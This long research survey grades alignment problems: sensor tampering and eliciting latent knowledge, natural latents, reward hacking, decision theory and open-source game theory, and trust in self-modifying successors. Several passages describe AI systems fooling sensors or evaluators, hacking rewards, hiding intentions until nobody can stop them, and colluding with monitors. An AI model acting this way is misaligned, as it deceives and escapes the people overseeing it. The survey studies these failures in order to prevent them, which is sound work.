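Taylor and colleagues describe a system meant to make sure someone gets lunch. Its training data come from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food in the room. An object that fools all three fits the training data as well as a real sandwich does. Extra sensors would make such an object harder to produce, but a more capable system might fool those too.

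Their suggestion starts with a person putting a real sandwich in the room. The system notes which state *G* of its world-model it now believes the world is in. A **feature map** φ then summarizes each state as a short list of numbers, and a state gets a higher utility the closer its features are to φ(*G*). The features should be ones that help predict future observations. Taylor and colleagues test this on three states:

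- In state A, there is a real sandwich in the room.
- In state B, there is a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and the system has tricked the person into pressing the button.
- In state C, the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a simulated world that it programmed.

A and B produce the same observations now, but moving the camera would expose the picture in B. Features that predict the results of possible actions should therefore differ between them. This method fails for C because the simulation can respond to every action exactly as a room with a sandwich would, so φ(C) can equal φ(A).

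To repair this, Taylor and colleagues suggest allowing only features that change slowly. Just before C, the system can still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so its features should be far from φ(A). If the distance is 10 just before the system enters the simulation, and features can move by at most 1 per step, then φ(C) is still at least 9 away from φ(A).

They offered this as an idea that still needed formal work and experiments. A limit per step still lets the features drift to φ(A) over ten steps inside the simulation. Slow features would also be late to register a real sandwich, which someone can put down in a second.

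Taylor and colleagues also discuss versions of AIXI that learn a utility function over states of the world, as Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard had proposed. Someone must still specify what a state is, a prior over utility functions, and how observations count as evidence about those functions. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed in 2016 that an agent can sometimes treat rewards as evidence about the right utility function, which helps with the third task. Specifying what a state is raises the ontology identification problem again.

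### Asking the model what it knows

Another approach is to ask the system whether its sensors are showing the truth. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, and the system carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly after tampering, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. A second program, the **reporter**, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

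Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The **direct translator** finds the answer in the predictor's model. For instance, if that model records what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The **human simulator** works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Both give the same answers to questions that people can answer correctly, so training on those answers doesn't favour either. They differ in the cases that matter most, when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

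The three researchers tried many changes to the training, and for each they looked for a conceivable case in which a bad reporter would still do well:

| Change to the training | How a bad reporter could survive |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the results | It infers everything that people could work out, but misses tampering that relies on physics they don't know. |
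| AI assistants first help people learn more science | Training a predictor may find some facts far more cheaply than science can, so people still lag behind. |
| People adopt the most predictive model that a search can find | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". |
| Prefer simple reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person. |
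| Prefer fast reporters | Simulating a person may be quick on the training cases. |
| Prefer reporters that rely on early steps of the predictor's calculation | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the theft will happen. |
| Prefer reporters that work with few other predictors | It memorizes its own predictor, if that is simple, and gives nonsense answers with any other. |

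This test is very strict, since one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method. The methods in the table therefore come with no guarantee, but some might still work on real systems. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the part of the problem where the predictor's model differs from ours. They were unsure whether it was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

The Alignment Research Center also held a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by basing its answers on some irrelevant difference between the worlds.

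In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved that one kind of training cannot guarantee that an AI system answers honestly, meaning that it gives the answers it finds most probable. Suppose an evaluator marks the system's answers correctly throughout training but would be wrong in some other situation. Training that accepts any agent that performs as well as possible on the training cases may then produce one that gives the answers the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and their pattern is learnable, every fully capable agent will do this.

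The theorem assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so honest reporting is hard to guarantee even without a difference in ontology. But the result doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't rule out training that also uses information about a system's internal workings.

### Concepts that different minds share

Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model would be easier if all good models had to contain some of the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this is true. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice's latent Λ is a **natural latent** if it meets two conditions:

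- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any fair-sized chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in two distant chunks are nearly independent.

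Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent also accounts for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, then Alice's natural latent Λ is a function of Bob's latent. Both $X_1$ and $X_2$ contain the information in Λ, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must include it. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine Λ, because Bob could use either one as his latent.

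The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that wins the first batch usually wins the second, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits.

Many concepts don't meet the conditions. If two witnesses to an event are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, the event explains why their reports agree. But neither report alone is enough to be certain what happened, so there is no exact natural latent. Nobody has shown that "diamond" is a natural latent in the models that matter, let alone "person" or "happiness". The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so Alice still has to find it.

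**Selection theorems** show what an agent must represent to perform well. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (March 2026) studies agents that bet on what they will observe after a series of actions. Suppose an event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another, and the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two. The agent has to bet the same way in both cases, so on average it loses at least 44% of the success rate it could have had. Agents that do well on such bets must therefore distinguish such histories in memory.

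Nayebi proves that if two agents do nearly perfectly on the same bets, and their memories contain no distinctions beyond those the bets test, then each one's memory states are a relabelling of the other's. This is encouraging for translation, but the result depends on which bets the agents face. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. For example, a vault system doesn't need to represent the difference between real and fake diamonds if that difference never affects the results of its tasks.

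### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers can also search directly for human concepts in trained networks. In an early example, *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in two language models without specifying them in advance. It found a category in ELMo that matched people and one in BERT that matched dates. The method could easily miss other structure, so failing to find a concept was weak evidence that it was absent.

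A more recent tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept. The results depend heavily on the settings. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports that one standard recipe left 0.04% of the entries permanently unused on a small model and 56.5% on a larger one. It also cites a 2025 comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, in which simple classifiers trained on the raw activity always did better than those that used the dictionaries.

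So a network can contain a usable trace of a human concept, and labelled examples are often the best way to find it. But people supply the labels, so in the vault example, a classifier trained only on cases that people can judge might find either "the diamond is there" or "a person would think the diamond is there". This is again the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, though looking inside the network gives researchers more evidence.

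### Reward hacking

Taylor and colleagues describe **reward hacking** as an AI system taking control of the mechanism that dispenses its reward, and trace the whole problem to the lack of suitable environmental goals. A system that wanted a sandwich in the room, rather than a camera image of one, would gain nothing by tampering with the camera. Punishing a system for trying to control its reward may not help. Soares and Fallenstein argued that punishment would only give a capable agent a reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

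The diagnosis fits sensor tampering well, but it covers less of what people now call reward hacking. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a learner that exploits glitches in a video game to get a very high score. The score is real, and the learner hasn't tampered with any sensor. Its designers chose the wrong goal, and describing that goal in terms of the game's true state would not have fixed the mistake. More capable systems are better at finding both kinds of loophole.

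### Grades

Ontology identification remains open. De Blanc's method works for small models that resemble each other, but nobody has a general method for finding a goal's objects in an arbitrary model. Work on natural latents has made progress on which models allow this, because it gives conditions under which a concept must carry over from one model to another. The problem still doesn't count as partly solved, because the conditions apply to one concept at a time and nobody has shown that the things people care about meet them. Friedl and colleagues worry that a question may refer to something with no counterpart in the system's model. This doesn't make the problem ill-posed, since the entry already allows for models where identification fails.

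The problem of **multi-level world-models** has been reformulated. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build models in which one could locate the objects a goal refers to. Christiano and colleagues, and the researchers who use sparse autoencoders, instead try to interpret a network that has already been trained. Succeeding at that wouldn't provide a way to build multi-level models.

**Generalizable environmental goals remain an open problem.** The slow-feature repair was only a sketch and appears to have gaps. A reliable reporter would solve much of the problem, since people could reject any plan that involved tampering, but none of the proposed training methods is known to produce one. The 2016 agenda required solutions that keep working as systems become more capable, but the human simulator fails when tampering is clever.

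## Decision theory: what would happen if a fixed program chose differently

An agent that can find its goal in its model of the world still has to choose between actions. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each available action and choose the one with the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein saw a difficulty with this method when the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, so it isn't clear what "would happen" means for the others.

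The 2014 agenda has two entries on this problem. The **theory of counterfactuals** is meant to provide a procedure that always identifies the best action available to a given agent. The **logical counterfactuals** entry covers what would follow for other algorithms if a fixed program chose differently, and whether such suppositions can be formalized satisfactorily.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. **Causal decision theory** compares actions by what they physically cause. Neither copy can affect the other, so each treats the other's move as fixed and defects, because defecting is worth 1 more in either case. Both get 0. But two identical programs can't make different moves, so the only possible results are 2 each and 0 each.

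We can easily add that if one copy cooperated, the other would too. Soares and Fallenstein then asked what counts as a copy. The opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or do the same thing only 98% of the time. If it runs a slightly unreliable version of the agent's own code, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × (−1) = 1.94, and defecting is worth 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. But the agent can't choose based on the rate of agreement alone, because an unrelated program could also match it 98% of the time just because both usually cooperate. The agent would then gain by defecting, since its choice wouldn't change the opponent's move.

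### The five-and-ten problem

One might try to define "what would happen" by logical implication, so that an agent looks for proofs of sentences like "if I take this action, I get this much". Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agency includes a case where this fails on a very easy choice. An agent *A* can take $5 or $10, and its payoff *U* is whatever it takes. It knows its own code and the world's code. It spends some time searching Peano Arithmetic (PA) for proofs of sentences of the form

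$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = x) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \rightarrow U = y)$$

If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let S be the sentence with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, which looks plainly false. Now consider what follows if S has a proof short enough for the agent to find:

1. The agent finds a proof that favours the $5, so it takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes 5 and gets 5.
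3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false.
4. So S is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning about the agent's code, so it proves that if S has a short enough proof, S is true. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, S has such a proof if the agent's search limit is high enough. The agent finds it and takes the $5. Everything PA has proved is true, but the claim about the $10 is true only because the agent acts on it.

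transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, tells a similar story as a parable. A delivery robot takes an hour, and the customer produces a route that would have taken 15 minutes. The robot replies that it believed this route would have taken six hours. As the robot is deterministic and never took the other route, no observation can refute it.

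A known patch for the five-and-ten agent makes it first search for a proof that it will *not* take some action, and take that action if it finds one. Suppose there were a short proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. Together with the world's code, it would give a proof a few lines longer that the agent doesn't take the $10. The patched agent would find this proof and take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, then, no such short proof exists. The patch works for the $5 and the $10, but a real machine with this rule would do something terrible if it ever proved that it wouldn't. The patch also rules out only short proofs of wrong counterfactuals, and doesn't explain what makes a counterfactual right.

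### Choosing a policy in advance

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed **updateless decision theory**. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation, using the beliefs it had before observing anything. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

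| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on seeing heads knows that the $10,000 is out of reach, so it refuses. An updateless agent pays.

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) extends this to groups. A thousand agents run the same deterministic procedure. Each can pay $1 to volunteer, and if anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million. If all the agents see the same thing, they all do the same thing, so nobody should volunteer. If each agent instead has a unique number from 1 to 1,000, an agent that doesn't yet know its number expects about $999,000 under the policy "only number 1 volunteers". But "only number 2 volunteers" is equally good, so the agents succeed only if they all break the tie in the same way. An agent that already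 knows it is number 1 would prefer not to adopt the first policy.

**Functional decision theory** (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, is a close relative. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes it as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to an earlier one by Yudkowsky. Its rule is

$$\text{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V \mid do\big(\underline{\text{FDT}(P, G, x)} = a\big)\big]$$

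*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *x* is what it has observed, and *V* is the value of the outcome. The underlined term is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of this very calculation. *G* is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which, including dependence that isn't causal. The *do* operator, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, sets a variable to a chosen value, cuts the arrows into it, and carries the effects along the arrows out of it.

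When the agent plays against an exact copy of itself, the graph has one variable for the output of their shared program, with arrows to both players' moves. Setting it to "cooperate" gives 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 0, so the agent cooperates. The hard part is building the graph, which the rule takes as given. Someone has to decide whether the opponent that matches 98% of the time gets an arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged this, and called finding such structure "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

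### Objections from philosophers

Many philosophers think FDT gives the wrong answers even when the graph is clear. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) discusses an agent that can take one or both of two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. An agent that can see the million would get $1,000 more by taking both, so Schwarz thinks it should. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with $1,000.

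MacAskill published a more extreme case in 2019. An agent must take one of two boxes, and the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor, which errs only once in a trillion trillion ($10^{24}$) times, has put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. It has left a note saying it predicted this, so the bomb is there. FDT still recommends the left-hand box. Its defenders reply that an agent with this policy almost never meets the bomb and otherwise saves $100. On average, the policy does better than always taking the right-hand box unless dying is worse than losing $10^{26}$.

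Much of this disagreement is about whether decision theory should judge a single act or a whole way of deciding. Soares and Fallenstein cared about which program to build, and so about the results of the whole program. These cases therefore count less against their project than against FDT as an account of rational choice. But the two entries were about identifying the best *action*, and the critics can reasonably take that to mean a single act.

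In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares replies to a related objection. Death has predicted which city someone will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. The person can stay in Damascus or pay for a trip to Aleppo. On the causal theory, whichever city they expect to be in, the other looks safer. On FDT, they meet Death either way, so they should stay and save the fare. A critic objected that someone who correctly believes they will stay is not making the best response to that belief. Soares answered that "best response" already assumes the causal theory's counterfactuals, and that staying is the best response on FDT's counterfactuals. That seems right, but then neither side can win the argument without an account of counterfactuals.

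Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* focuses on this gap. A *counterpossible* is a conditional that starts from something impossible, such as a program giving a different output from the one it actually gives. On the orthodox view, all counterpossibles are true, so "if this program cooperated, its copy would cooperate" and "if this program cooperated, its copy would defect" are both true. Functional decision theory needs a theory that distinguishes true counterpossibles from false ones, and Kocurek notes that its creators admit they don't have a satisfactory one.

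### Taylor's argument that there is nothing to find

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, October 2026), Jessica Taylor, the first author of the 2016 agenda, argues that counterfactuals about computations don't exist. FDT needs them, so she considers it ill-defined and impossible to formalize adequately. Yudkowsky and Soares had described the difficulty as technical, but she thinks it is also philosophical.

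Taylor starts with a consistent theory, such as PA, that can prove the output of any program that halts. In a computational counterfactual, we suppose, for example, that a program returns 1 on an input for which it really returns 0. The theory already proves that the program returns 0, so adding the supposition produces a contradiction, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. To get useful answers, we have to give up some axioms or rules of inference. But which consequences remain depends on what we give up, and the program's code doesn't determine the right choice. By contrast, Pearl explained how observation and experiment can reveal the structure of physical causes.

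Taylor argues separately for a weaker conclusion, that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, and the case for that is very strong. The claim that these counterfactuals don't exist is harder to establish, because some statements of this kind do seem to have definite answers. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny, 2018) compares two claims about tasks that no computer can do. It is true that if a program could decide which sentences of logic are valid, a program could also decide which programs halt. It is false that if a program could decide validity, a program could also decide every truth of arithmetic, even though both claims start from the same impossible assumption.

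This is good evidence against treating all counterpossibles alike. But Jenny's examples have a clear test, which is whether a machine with the answers to the first problem could solve the second. Nobody has a comparable test for the supposition that a particular program returns "cooperate". *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* offers a philosophical foundation for one, but it only sketches an informal scheme and leaves the formal version for later.

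MacAskill argued that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until someone chooses how to interpret its inputs and outputs. Some defenders of FDT reply that they need such facts for other reasons, for example if consciousness depends on what a brain computes. Such facts would help identify the agent's copies, but they wouldn't settle what would happen if all the copies chose differently.

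Taylor herself has also suggested avoiding the impossible supposition by letting an agent's choice of policy affect what it expects its own source code to be. An agent considering cooperation would suppose that it has code that cooperates, which is possible if it isn't certain of its code. If it also knows that its opponent runs the same code, it can infer that the opponent cooperates. This approach is attractive for real agents, which rarely know their own code in full, but the 2014 entry is explicitly about a given procedure.

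### Learning what would happen

Another approach is to let the agent learn the consequences of its choices. A logical inductor can estimate the payoff conditional on the agent's program returning each action. Its estimates for actions the agent never takes can be arbitrary, which allows a version of the five-and-ten mistake. The usual remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally.

This causes trouble in the prisoner's dilemma with a copy. Suppose both copies normally cooperate, but each has an independent 1% chance in every round of picking a move at random. The agent's copy then cooperates 99.5% of the time, whatever the agent does. Nearly all of the agent's defections are random, and their average payoff is 0.995 × 3 = 2.985, against 1.985 for cooperating. So the agent learns to defect, and its copy does the same. If the copies instead made the same random moves at the same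 time, each would learn that their moves always match. The agent was supposed to learn what would happen if it deliberately chose differently, but what it learns depends on how it explores.

**Policy selection**, which Demski explored at MIRI, combines logical induction with updatelessness. The agent uses an early set of the inductor's prices to choose a policy, then follows that policy as it learns more. This helps with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the "coin" is whether the millionth digit of π is even. An agent that has computed the digit already knows the outcome, so it has to judge policies by what it believed before computing it.

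Nobody has a general rule for how far back the agent should go. If it goes back too far, its prices are nearly meaningless, and it may pay for possibilities that a little arithmetic would rule out. If it doesn't go back far enough, it already knows the digit and refuses to pay. The number of policies is also a problem for any agent with limited computing power. After ten yes-or-no observations there are 1,024 possible histories, so an agent with two actions to choose from has $2^{1024}$ policies, or about $10^{308}$.

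Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism handles predictors more neatly. In counterfactual mugging, its worst-case agent can consider two environments, one where the predictor expects it to pay and one where the predictor expects it to refuse. The theory adds an artificial rule that the agent gets an infinite reward if it acts against the prediction. The worst case for each policy is then the environment where the prediction is right, which gives $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing. The agent therefore pays without supposing that a fixed program does something it doesn't. But the rule has no effect if the agent never reaches the situation that the prediction is about, because it can't contradict the prediction there.

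### Programs that cooperate by proof

Researchers have made much more progress on a different form of the agenda's example. **Open-source game theory** is the study of programs that can read each other's code before they move. Levine begins with CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but they defect if one has an extra space in its code.

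**FairBot** cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. Soares and Fallenstein had already cited the 2014 work that introduced it, by Mihály Bárász and five co-authors, as a promising direction. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other cooperates. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proved φ, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate, so φ would be true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and both programs cooperate. If PA proves only truths about these programs, FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

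This is almost the same argument that misled the five-and-ten agent. In both cases, a sentence is true because a program acts on a proof of that sentence. But FairBot only has to determine what its opponent actually does. It never has to work out what would happen if it made the other choice, and its programmer wrote its rule for choosing.

FairBot may search forever for a proof. In 2019, Andrew Critch, who also co-wrote the 2016 agenda, proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which covers programs that search only for proofs of up to *k* symbols. Two copies of such a program cooperate if *k* is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks this theory in the proof assistant Lean. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, most written by AI agents over about two months.

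Duclaux and colleagues also solved an open problem about two of these programs. DupocBot, a bounded FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In the formal system they use, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

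Some questions about the length of proofs remain open:

- Levine lists the problem of how large *k* must be before two bounded FairBots cooperate. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show whether a real program could afford the search.
- Duclaux and colleagues can't settle some matches where one program has to prove that another's search fails. One of their programs cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, but only after searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. To cooperate with it, DupocBot must prove in *k* symbols that a *k*-symbol search finds nothing. If it could, the formal system could prove in about *k* symbols that it has no contradiction of about that length, and nobody knows whether it can.

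Simulation avoids these questions about proofs. Levine describes programs that run the opponent's code and respond to the result, but with a small probability act without simulating. Suppose each program cooperates without simulating 5% of the time and otherwise copies the opponent's simulated move. When two of them meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average, and both cooperate. However, such a program also cooperates 5% of the time with one that always defects.

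Work on proof-based agents continues. In December 2026, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, by transhumanist_atom_understander, described a FairBot that searches simultaneously for a proof that it should cooperate and a proof that it should defect. It cooperates with itself and defects against a program that always defects. The author found the conditions for cooperating and defecting by brute force and has no rationale for them.

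Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about each other, which is closer to the case of the 98% copy. In one set of experiments, each program cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. Transparency ranged from 0, where programs had no information about their opponents, to 1, where they could identify the opposing program exactly. At 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection, and at 0.48 every simulated population came to cooperate fully. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might use the same ability to collude.

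### Grades

The **theory of counterfactuals** is **open**. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that always identifies the best action. FDT is a candidate only if someone supplies its graph, and the learning methods fail when exploration misleads the agent or a prediction goes untested. FairBot's hand-written rule solves one important kind of game, which isn't enough to mark the problem "partly solved". The problem isn't marked "ill-posed" either, because a procedure might not need logical counterfactuals, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't need them in some cases.

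**Logical counterfactuals** are **open, disputed as ill-posed**. No formal account determines what would follow if a fixed program returned something other than what it does return. Taylor's argument is serious enough to justify marking the problem as disputed, but not closed, because Jenny's examples show that at least some reasoning from impossible suppositions about computation has right and wrong answers.

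## Vingean reflection: trusting a more capable successor

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It can't rely on this with a much smarter opponent, because a program that could work out all of the opponent's moves in advance would be just as smart. Soares and Fallenstein thought this limitation would matter most when an AI system rewrites itself or builds its replacement. They compare a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general would have to run a whole war and would invent strategies that nobody had thought to check.

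In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed the **Vingean principle**, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, which says that an agent has to judge a smarter successor on general grounds, without computing what the successor would do in every situation. The 2014 entry on **Vingean reflection** is about how agents can do this reliably. The entry on the **Löbian obstacle** is about how agents can become very confident in others that reason similarly, while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference.

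### Where the proof fails

The robot in the earlier example acts only on a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that the action is safe, and it aims to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule.

1. The robot can see from the successor's code that before taking any action *b*, the successor will have proved in PA that *b* is safe.
2. The robot doesn't know which actions these will be, so it needs the general principle □safe(*b*) → safe(*b*).
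3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for actions that it can prove safe anyway. If even one possible action is unsafe, PA can't prove the general principle, unless PA proves falsehoods. The successor would never take that action, but the robot can't prove this in general.

Adding the principle as a new axiom allows only one more generation of successors. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. A robot that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but not one that uses T₁. A robot that starts with T₃ can therefore build a successor that uses T₂, which can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₀. The last robot can't approve any successor of this kind. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each agent's logic has to be weaker than its parent's, even though the agents are supposed to be improving.

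The problem also affects machines that edit their own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a machine can't even affirm that its current reasoning is sound. The problem also extends beyond arithmetic to logics of knowledge, which usually include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), if such a logic also allows self-referential sentences and the other steps in Löb's proof, it implies that the agent knows every statement, true or false.

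### The procrastination paradox

One might simply let each agent assume that whatever the next one proves is true. Yudkowsky showed in 2013 how this can go wrong. Suppose a robot has to press a button at least once, and any day will do. Each morning, it looks for a proof that a robot will press the button on some later day. If it finds one, it leaves the button alone. Otherwise it presses the button. Today's robot can now reason as follows:

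1. Tomorrow's robot will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it leaves the button alone, it will have proved that a later robot will press it.
3. Whatever tomorrow's robot proves is true, so in that case a later robot will press the button.
4. Either way, a robot will press the button after today, so today's robot can leave it alone.

Each day's robot has the same proof available, so no robot ever presses the button, and each one has proved something false. Löb's theorem prevents this mistake in PA by ruling out step 3. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must let an agent approve a good successor but not an endless series of delays.

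### Partial solutions and their costs

Fallenstein proposed a method called **parametric polymorphism**, which adds a symbol κ to PA. It stands for an unspecified whole number. For every statement φ about κ, there is a new axiom:

$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

Here □ means "provable in this extended system". If κ is above zero, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

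Suppose a robot must prove that there will be no accident in the next κ steps, and its successor will act only on a proof of the same claim. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the robot can conclude from the successor's proof that the successor will avoid accidents for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor safely takes one step, so there will be no accident for κ steps in total. The successor uses the same logic as its parent, so the logic doesn't weaken with each generation. Every theorem of the system also holds with any natural number in place of κ, so the robots are safe for ten steps or a million.

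This method also avoids the procrastination paradox. The claim "a later robot will press the button" doesn't mention κ, so the robot could trust its successor's proof only if it knew that κ was above zero. It can't prove this, so it presses the button itself. But this also means it can't leave such a task to a successor on general grounds, even when that would be sensible. The method suits goals like "nothing goes wrong for κ steps", but not goals that an agent only has to achieve eventually.

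Other approaches from this period have different costs:

| Approach | How it gets around the obstacle | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count down to a deadline | An agent with 100 steps left uses T₁₀₀, its successor uses T₉₉, and so on. | Someone has to set a limit on the number of steps in advance. |
| Restrict the successor | The successor only proves theorems for its parent, or the parent can't rewrite certain parts of its own code. | The successor can't act on its own, or the machine can't improve those parts. |
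| Replace "true" with "assertible" | The system can affirm that everything it proves is assertible. | An agent can't generally conclude that a statement is true because it is assertible. |
| Use probabilities | The system's beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate to within any margin. | No computer can calculate the probabilities exactly. |

*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests the second and third approaches. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász developed the fourth in 2013, but Fallenstein found a version of the procrastination paradox in it the following year. This supports Soares and Fallenstein's view that the obstacle isn't just an artifact of formal logic.

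### Trusting one's own later beliefs

Logical inductors made more progress with probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its future prices. Let $P_n(\varphi)$ be the price of a sentence φ on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. As *n* grows, roughly,

$$P_n\big(\varphi \text{ is true and } P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p \cdot P_n\big(P_m(\varphi) > p\big)$$

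For example, suppose an inductor assigns a 50% probability to pricing a sentence above $0.90 on some later day. It should then assign a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% to the sentence being true and priced above $0.90 on that day. It therefore defers to its later opinion without working out what that opinion will be. The exact theorem blurs the cutoff at *p* slightly, which avoids paradoxes about sentences that refer to their own prices.

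This is still far from enough to justify trusting a successor's actions, because a successor could have accurate beliefs and bad goals. The theorem also covers only the same inductor with more time to compute, while a redesigned successor might form its beliefs differently. Since the result holds only in the limit, it doesn't establish whether the inductor can be trusted on the particular day when it has to approve a rewrite.

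Reflective oracles don't solve the problem either. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski points out that an agent with such an oracle can see the output of any computation, including its successor's. An agent can easily trust a successor whose every action it can predict, but the Vingean principle rules out such prediction. Demski also mentions that Sam Eisenstat proved a limited result about agents that use logical induction to make decisions.

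### Payor's lemma

Demski has lost interest in getting agents to prove that every action is safe, and thinks that results based on probabilities are strong enough and need less suspicious-looking tricks. But reasoning like Löb's may still be useful for cooperation, and there Demski hopes to replace Löb's theorem with **Payor's lemma**, named after James Payor. It states that if a system proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then it also proves *x*. The proof is short:

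1. The statement *x* → (□*x* → *x*) is true by the rules for "if". So if *x* is provable, □*x* → *x* is provable too, which gives □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
2. Combining this with the assumption gives □*x* → *x*.
3. The system has now proved □*x* → *x*, so it can also prove □(□*x* → *x*).
4. By the assumption, *x* follows.

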